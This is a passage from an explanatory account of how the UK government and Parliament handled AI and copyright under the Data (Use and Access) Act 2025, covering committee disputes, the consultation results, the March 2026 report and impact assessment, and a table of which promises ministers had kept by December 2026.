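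A week later Dinenage welcomed the government's extra reporting duties but said they missed the point, since companies were using creators' work without permission or payment. She called the government's offer "a thinly veiled attempt to kick the can down the road". On 14 May Bryant had argued that the Lords amendments would not "deliver anything now". Dinenage used the same argument against him, saying that reports due in nine months instead of twelve were much less likely to bring creators transparency quickly than the amendments he had opposed.

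### An invitation on a Friday evening

The offer included a cross-party working group of MPs and peers on AI and copyright. Kyle wrote to committee chairs about it on 6 June, four days before the Commons debate. He wanted their committees to send representatives to join other parliamentarians involved in the dispute, so that Parliament would have "a voice directly into DSIT", his department.

Dinenage and Onwurah objected on 10 June in a joint letter with Dame Meg Hillier, chair of the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. They complained that the invitations had gone to generic inboxes on the Friday evening, that nobody had consulted them beforehand, and that the group's status, membership and purpose were unclear. The group also had the same title, "AI and copyright", as the work their committees were doing. Beyond the Vote's *Joint letter from the Chairs of the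 Liaison Committee* (2025) summarises their complaints, including their worry that people might confuse helping a government consultation with holding the government to account.

Joining the group could make it harder for the committee to hold the minister to account. An MP on Dinenage's committee might see a draft disclosure rule there and suggest changes. If the committee later questioned the minister about a weak rule, that MP would be examining a policy she had helped to write, and the minister could answer that the committee's own representative had been consulted. The department would also decide what the group discussed and which papers it saw, whereas a select committee sets its own agenda. Dinenage told the Commons she feared ministers would use the group to report on their meetings with industry, when they should be listening to Parliament. She called it a "distraction technique",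 but said the committee would take part if it went ahead.

The government promised in the Lords on 11 June that the group would not "replace or dilute" the work of select committees, according to Westminster Brief. Kyle apologised to the three chairs on 19 June, the day the Bill became law. He explained that ministers had failed to discuss the plan with them "in our haste to reassure MPs and peers", according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). His department would run the group with help from DCMS, and Parliament would not manage or pay for it. This removed some of the confusion, because MPs who joined would be advising a department, not doing Parliament's own work. Kyle still asked the committee chairs to help find members.

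Ministers were slow to set the group up. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in July they said they would invite all parliamentarians to express an interest. On 16 October, more than four months after the urgent invitation, Lisa Nandy told MPs that the government was still establishing the group, according to Westminster Brief's *Creative Copyright*. The Media Leader reported that after Kyle and Bryant had both left their posts, artists wrote to the prime minister about copyright enforcement and reminded him that the two men had promised to create the group.

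### How much the committee changed

On 3 June Bryant told Dinenage that some of the government's earlier commitments had "sprung directly from what her Select Committee asked us to do". He did not say which commitments, and he was being courteous to a committee chair while asking MPs to reject an amendment she supported.

The economic impact assessment is the most likely example. At the joint hearing, an MP asked the witnesses what they would do as parliamentarians, and Rogerson said he would ask for a more detailed impact assessment. Three weeks later the committees asked ministers for one covering each option. Kyle and Nandy did not promise it in March, but the government later added to the Bill a duty to publish an economic impact assessment of the options. This sequence fits Bryant's remark, though ministers might have added the duty without the committees' letter.

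Others could also claim credit for these concessions. When the government agreed to report on enforcement and on models trained overseas, ministers said that Kidron's amendment had highlighted both subjects. The committees had also raised them in February. On 10 June Bryant told the Conservatives that the government's additions to the Bill almost exactly matched amendments their party had proposed in the Commons. Within eight days, Bryant had linked the government's reporting commitments to the committee, to Kidron and to the Conservative front bench.

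The Lords probably had the most influence because, unlike the committee, it could delay the Bill. Ministers shortened the reporting deadline and widened the reports after repeated defeats in the Lords, and Dinenage herself said they were trying to placate peers. The committee's evidence and letters gave critics in the Commons material, and its cross-party membership made those critics harder to dismiss as partisan.

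The committee may also have helped to turn ministers against the opt-out. Eight days after Dinenage complained to Bryant that the government had caused panic by naming a preferred option, Kyle told MPs that he regretted naming one. But the creative industries had campaigned against the proposal for months. The one measure Dinenage had asked for in October 2024 was disclosure of training data. Ministers agreed to write reports on disclosure but left developers free to keep their data secret.

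## The reports the government promised and what followed

Sections 135 to 137 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 deal with AI and copyright. They require ministers to publish documents but not to change the law, and they do not require AI developers to disclose anything.

### What the Act required

Section 135 required an assessment of the economic impact of each of the consultation's four options on copyright owners, AI developers and people who use AI. Section 136 required a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI systems. The UK government later explained that this report had to include ministers' proposals on technical standards, developers' access to data, disclosure of training data, licensing and enforcement, including enforcement by a regulator. Ministers had to consider individuals and small firms as well as large companies in both documents. According to Digital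 Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Bill requiring inquiry into use of copyright works*, Section 137 also required a progress statement within six months, unless both documents had already appeared.

Ministers had at first offered the reports within twelve months. On 4 June 2025 they cut the deadline to nine months, added the progress statement and agreed to cover enforcement and AI systems developed abroad. The Commons wrote these changes into the Bill on 10 June. The government did not know of any of the most powerful models having been trained in a British data centre, so without the addition on foreign systems its reports could have left those models out.

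According to *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026), the nine months began on 19 June 2025, the day the Act became law, so ministers had until 18 March 2026. The original twelve months would have run to 18 June 2026. By the same count, the progress statement was due by 18 December 2025.

The UK Government (2025) published the statement on 15 December, by which time Liz Kendall had replaced Peter Kyle as science secretary. Most of it was about process. About 80 officials had read the consultation responses without using AI, and four technical working groups had started work. The group on transparency was discussing what a legal duty to disclose might include. It had met on 2 December, more than six months after Kyle promised MPs such groups. The parliamentary working group that had annoyed the select committee chairs in June had also met,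 with MPs in October and with peers in November.

### The consultation results

The UK government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online survey and 1,410 by email. Across both, 81% of respondents backed option 1 (licences in every case), 10% backed option 0 (no change) and 3% backed option 3, the opt-out that ministers had preferred. Very few supported option 2, the broad exception. The December statement, which counted only the online survey, had put support at 88% for option 1 and 0.5% for option 2.

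These percentages are a poor guide to public opinion. Most respondents were creators or worked for the creative industries, and more than 3,000 responses followed templates that interested organisations had circulated. Technology companies mostly favoured options 2 and 3.

The 81% support for option 1 is better evidence of demand for disclosure than of demand for a stricter copyright law. Option 1 would have applied British licensing rules to models trained abroad, but many of its supporters were content with existing copyright law and chose it because it included transparency measures. More than 90% of those who answered a separate question wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training material.

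### What ministers decided in March 2026

Ministers published the report and the impact assessment on 18 March, the last permitted day. In a statement reproduced in UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), Kendall said the government "no longer has a preferred option". The report set aside the broad exception "at this time" but left open a narrower one for research or other public purposes. Such an exception might let a laboratory train a model on journal articles to look for new medicines, but would not let a company train a music generator on songs. The government wanted more evidence before settling the terms.

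The UK government agreed that disclosure of AI training material could help copyright owners assert their rights, but proposed only to develop "best practice" with industry and to watch how foreign rules worked. California's disclosure law, which took effect in January 2026, requires generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training datasets, including whether they contain copyright material and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

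Some respondents had suggested a system that would be more useful to individual creators. A developer would publish a list of its datasets, and copyright owners could then ask about particular works, much as people can already ask a company what personal data it holds on them. The developer would not have to publish a list of every work. Developers still objected to the cost of identifying individual works. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, told the government that documentation was not unduly burdensome with the right tools, and that its best-documented datasets were also the most downloaded. Ministers did not choose between these positions. Under voluntary best practice, a company could still refuse a copyright owner's request without facing a penalty.

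The government also decided not to intervene in licensing. Both industries had asked it to stay out of negotiations, although the creative industries had wanted compulsory disclosure to strengthen their bargaining position. According to the report, 14 licensing deals in 2024 involved content companies with British parent companies, all in news or academic publishing. HarperCollins had reportedly offered $5,000 a book, to be split equally between author and publisher. Individual creators and small firms were much less likely to get a direct deal. The Copyright Licensing Agency was developing a collective licence for training generative AI, which might help some of them.

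Ministers considered the existing enforcement system effective, though they promised to study the barriers to using it. They rejected a new regulator and new duties for existing ones, which ruled out the role Kidron had proposed for the Information Commissioner. Copyright owners can already bring claims worth up to £10,000 without a lawyer in a specialist small claims court. This limits a novelist's costs, but she still has to find the evidence for her claim.

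The government chose to leave the law on models trained abroad as the High Court had interpreted it in the Getty case while the appeal continued. It still feared that stricter rules would keep models off the British market, and added that this would harm British start-ups building on them. It also hoped that court rulings elsewhere would lead to more licensing of British works.

Ministers were more willing to act on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. Performers' rights protect recordings of an actor's performances, so they may not help if AI produces a new performance in the actor's voice. The government promised to consider a new right over a person's likeness. Its most definite proposal for changing copyright law was to end protection for works that a computer generates without a human author, which would not help anyone find out whether a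 developer had trained on their work.

Section 136 required proposals on disclosure, licensing and enforcement. The report made proposals on each, mostly to monitor, review or study. This probably satisfied the section, which did not require ministers to propose legislation, but it gave copyright owners no new way to obtain information.

### The reasons for delay

Ministers gave several reasons for not legislating. The creative and AI industries disagreed, evidence on the effects of copyright law was weak, and the licensing market was changing quickly. More than 70 copyright cases involving AI had reportedly begun in American courts, and European courts were still interpreting the EU's exception. The government said it would not reform copyright until it was confident the changes would benefit the economy and the public.

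The pending American cases are a reasonable ground for delaying a copyright exception, which might attract few developers if American courts allow the same training as fair use, and many more if they do not. They are a weaker ground for delaying disclosure rules, because creators can use the information however the courts rule. The EU and California had already introduced such rules, and the government acknowledged that similar British rules would add little cost for companies complying with the EU's. It could still reasonably wait to see whether the EU's summaries helped anyone before requiring similar ones.

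Developers' secrecy about their training data also contributes to the lack of evidence. The UK government cited a survey in which 99% of creators said that AI companies had scraped their work without consent. It also cited a survey of artists in which 22% said that developers had used their work for training and 63% were unsure. The surveys covered different groups, but few respondents in either can have known what was in a developer's dataset. Waiting will not produce better evidence unless developers disclose more.

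Kyle had promised MPs rapid legislation, but Kendall did not say when any would be introduced. If the Commons had accepted amendment 49F, ministers would have had to publish a draft Bill on disclosure by 18 June 2026.

### The impact assessment

The assessment compared the options with two possible futures under existing law. In one, developers continue to train in countries with permissive copyright law and pay little for works that are freely available online. In the other, court rulings, foreign legislation or better blocking tools lead them to buy more licences. A broad British exception would cost copyright owners relatively little in the first case, because developers would seldom be paying anyway, and considerably more in the second.

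Option 1 could increase licensing income, but might also reduce the choice of AI models in Britain. Option 2 was the most favourable to AI companies and the most likely to reduce creators' income. The effects of option 3 depended on how many copyright owners opted out and whether developers respected their choices. The government put no monetary value on the costs and benefits of any option.

The large figures in the document describe the industries concerned and do not measure the effects of changing copyright law:

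| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output of the creative industries, 2024 | £146 billion |
| Output of the AI sector, 2024 | £12 billion |
| Possible output of the AI sector, 2030 | £20–90 billion |
| Possible gain from AI use across the economy, 2030 | £55–140 billion |

The first two figures overlap because the creative industries' total includes £62 billion from software and computer services, a category that contains a significant part of the AI sector. The last estimate, based on work by the OECD, covers productivity gains from AI in general, and the government could not say how much of those gains depended on copyright.

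There was little evidence that copyright was holding back the use of AI. In an official survey, about 1% of businesses said copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI. But the government thought existing law effectively stopped companies from training large general-purpose models in Britain. The UK's share of notable new models had fallen from about 11% in 2010–14 to about 3% in 2020–24, though the government acknowledged that factors other than copyright might also explain the decline.

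On disclosure, it cited a survey in which 83% of respondents from the AI sector expected a transparency requirement to delay products, but warned that the trade body behind the survey represented companies that largely supported a copyright exception. It also wrote that developers had not withdrawn their leading models from the EU in response to its transparency rules.

In February 2025 the two Commons committees had asked for a full assessment of each option. The assessment they got covered each option, including its effects on small firms, but was hardly complete. The government said that any legislation would need a further, full assessment. A peer later asked whether a document with no preferred option satisfied section 135. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, replied on 28 April 2026 that the section required an assessment of the four options in the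 consultation. The section did not require ministers to choose one.

A more serious weakness was that the government never assessed disclosure by itself. Option 1 combined it with rules for models trained abroad, and option 3 with a new copyright exception. Dinenage and the Financial Times had wanted transparency added to existing copyright law, but after fifteen months of consultation and analysis, ministers still had no separate estimate of what that would cost or achieve.

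### The Lords committee and other reactions

The International Publishers Association attributed the government's change of position to pressure from creators and negotiations with AI firms. Dinenage later wrote that many in the creative industries were relieved about the opt-out, but complained that ministers had not said what regulation they planned while the technology kept advancing.

AI companies had not obtained the exception they wanted either. In the consultation, OpenAI and Anthropic had argued for a broad exception, and Google for a modified version of the opt-out. AI companies still needed licences to train in Britain on most copyright works. But those training abroad could still offer their models in the UK without a new British duty to disclose what they had used.

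The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had recommended a firmer approach in *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), published on 6 March, twelve days before the government's report. The committee wanted the law to impose transparency requirements on large AI developers. Limiting the duty to large companies would answer much of the objection that disclosure would overwhelm start-ups. The committee's members included Lord Knight of Weymouth, who had sided with ministers in the last Lords vote on 49F.

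In her statement on 18 March, Kendall cited the Lords report as recognising that it would take time to get the policy right, but she did not mention that the committee wanted compulsory disclosure. The UK Government replied formally on 15 May in *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026), again relying on best practice. The committee answered that best practice alone would not promote licensing, make companies comply or allow robust enforcement, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*.

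The committee also suggested that the government require greater transparency from firms supported by its new fund for British AI companies. Ministers could do this without waiting for a new copyright law. But the requirement would not apply to the large American developers whose training practices had caused most of the dispute.

### Promises after March

Kendall announced four further pieces of work in March. She promised a summer consultation on digital replicas and a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn. She also promised a review of how creators can control their work online, which would cover input transparency, and a working group to help smaller creative businesses license their work. She gave no completion date for the review or the working group.

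Phelan's petition for a statutory disclosure duty had passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a reply, and the government answered it on 27 August. It said the review was considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. A statutory duty remained possible, but the government did not commit to one and still gave no date for the review.

The reply came from a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Andy Burnham had become prime minister during 2026, and the government had reorganised its departments. In January the science and culture departments jointly led the policy. By October the culture department had become the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and Dinenage's committee had changed its name to match.

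In her letter of 13 October, which the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee published under its new name, Dinenage asked Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, which minister and department were now in charge. She also asked how he would protect creators' interests in the government's AI strategy and support collective licensing. Turning to the unfinished work from March, she requested a date for the digital replicas consultation, "originally scheduled for summer 2026", and for the review of creator control. She asked what progress ministers had made in setting up the labelling taskforce, and whether they still expected its interim report that autumn. She asked for answers by 30 October, but no published reply had been found by early December.

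Ministers met every deadline in the Act. They were less reliable about promises that had no legal force.

| Promise | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress statement | 18 December 2025 | Kept, on 15 December |
| Impact assessment | 18 March 2026 | Kept, without monetary estimates |
| Report on copyright and AI | 18 March 2026 | Kept |
| Parliamentary working group | No date | Kept, with first meetings in October and November 2025 |
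| Consultation on digital replicas | Summer 2026 | Late; still awaited on 13 October |
| Interim report on labelling | Autumn 2026 | Outstanding; no published report known |
| Review of creator control and transparency | No date | Outstanding; work under way in August |
| Working group for smaller creative businesses | No date | Outstanding; ministers were still setting it up in August |
| Legislation on AI and copyright | No date | Outstanding; no Bill announced by 13 October |
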